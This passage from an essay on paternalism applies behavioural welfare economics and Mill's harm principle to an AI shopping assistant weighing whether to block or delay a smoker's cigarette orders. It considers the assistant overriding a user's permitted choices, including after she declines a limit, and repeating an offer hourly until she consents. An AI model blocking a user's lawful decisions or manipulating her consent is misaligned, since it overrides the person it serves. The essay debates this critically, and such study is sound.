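They find more support for the long-run criterion when they count only choices that settle a whole plan at once. On Sunday, Dana values that evening's cigarette at +1 and each later one at −2, so her best plan is to smoke on Sunday and then stop. Under this rule, the plan she would make at the beginning is the best one for her. If the first period is short, that plan is close to the best one under the long-run criterion. But an assistant she installed on Monday would start from a plan that includes Monday's cigarette.

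A more basic objection is that someone can choose consistently and still choose badly. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a drinker who gets 1 unit of utility from alcohol but loses 2 from being drunk. Drinking leaves him at −1, and staying sober would leave him at 0. He overlooks that drinking makes him drunk, and reasons that alcohol adds 1 unit whether he is drunk or sober. So he always drinks, and a criterion that respects all his choices ranks drinking first.

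Dalton and Ghosal show that choices alone can reveal such a problem, but only if the analyst observes them in two different settings and certain conditions hold. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the drinker's choices are suspect because he misunderstands the consequences of his options. That reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than his choices.

### Helping some users at little cost to others

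Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose *asymmetric paternalism*, a test for policies that doesn't require knowing which people are rational. A regulation passes if it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and places little burden on rational people. They apply the test to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law. *Camerer, et al. (2003) on Asymmetric Paternalism* (2015), an online outline of the article, adds that whether people's choices serve their well-being is an empirical question.

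A block fails this test because a rational addict loses 10 units. Delivering cigarettes the next day instead of within the hour comes closer to passing. Suppose a rational addict loses 1 unit from the inconvenience of the delay. The delay might prevent half of Dana's unwanted cigarettes, with her buying the rest at the corner shop. She would then gain 2 units if she is present-biased and 4 if cues trigger her smoking. At equal priors, the delay is worth +1.7. If she declines the commitment and the assistant has no other evidence, the delay is still worth +1.4, whereas blocking is worth −0.47. After all three signals, the delay is worth +3.3, about half as much as blocking.

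How much a delay harms rational users depends on the product. Marta would lose far more than 1 unit by waiting a day for a painkiller, so a delay that suits cigarettes could be cruel when applied to medicine.

Some defenders of paternalism would go further. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes that people who reject a nudge (a measure that steers them but leaves them free to choose) may have good reasons. But he thinks very strong evidence might justify mandates and bans, even to protect people from their own mistakes. His examples include trans fats and seatbelts. He also names several scholars who defend coercive paternalism, including Sarah Conly. Seatbelts are an easier case than cigarettes because wearing one is a minor burden for almost everyone.

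Bernheim and Rangel warn that once governments can treat choices as mistakes, they can condemn almost any way of life as contrary to people's "true" interests. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, mainly because it departed from a perceived norm. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want strong scientific evidence that a person's decision-making has malfunctioned before anyone disregards their choices.

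That history also shows that the signals in the table can mislead. A gay man surrounded by people who condemned him might have regretted his desires, tried repeatedly to suppress them and paid for treatment. An assistant that counted these as signs of a self-control problem would have mistaken other people's disapproval for his own values.

### When a beneficial override still wrongs someone

Some philosophers argue that overriding Dana's decision can wrong her even if it leaves her better off, because the decision was hers to make. If a friend forged a letter to end Dana's unhappy relationship, she could fairly complain, even if she later met someone better. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do or not do something.

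The stipulated example includes 8 units of harm for being overruled only if Dana is a rational addict. If being overruled wrongs her whatever the truth about her smoking, those 8 units should be included under every theory. Overriding her then leaves her 10 units worse off if she is rational, 4 units worse off if she is present-biased, and no better off if cues trigger her smoking, so no evidence about her smoking could make it worthwhile. Many defenders of autonomy would go further and refuse to put a number on the wrong, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any number.

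The objection is weaker when Dana isn't making a decision. Mill allowed that we may seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If a cue makes Dana smoke regardless of her preferences, stopping her is like holding him back. If she is present-biased and understands the harm, she is making a decision, even if she later regrets it.

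The hardest case is when Dana calmly declines a limit and the calculation still favors blocking. She has considered the offer and refused it, so blocking her would override a decision as well as a craving. Her refusal may depend on a false belief that she will quit next week without help. But the assistant has time to warn her, unlike someone who sees a stranger reach the bridge. It could show her ten weeks of her own failed forecasts and then offer the limit again.

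If she accepts, the assistant no longer has to override her in the same sense, because on Tuesday evening it will be enforcing the decision she made on Monday, even if she then objects. Letting her cancel the limit with a day's notice gives weight to both decisions. But Benthall and Shekman argue that consent is not enough to fulfill a fiduciary's duty, because a system can be designed to manipulate what its users agree to. An assistant that repeated the offer every hour until Dana gave in would have her consent, but little reason to think she wanted the limit.
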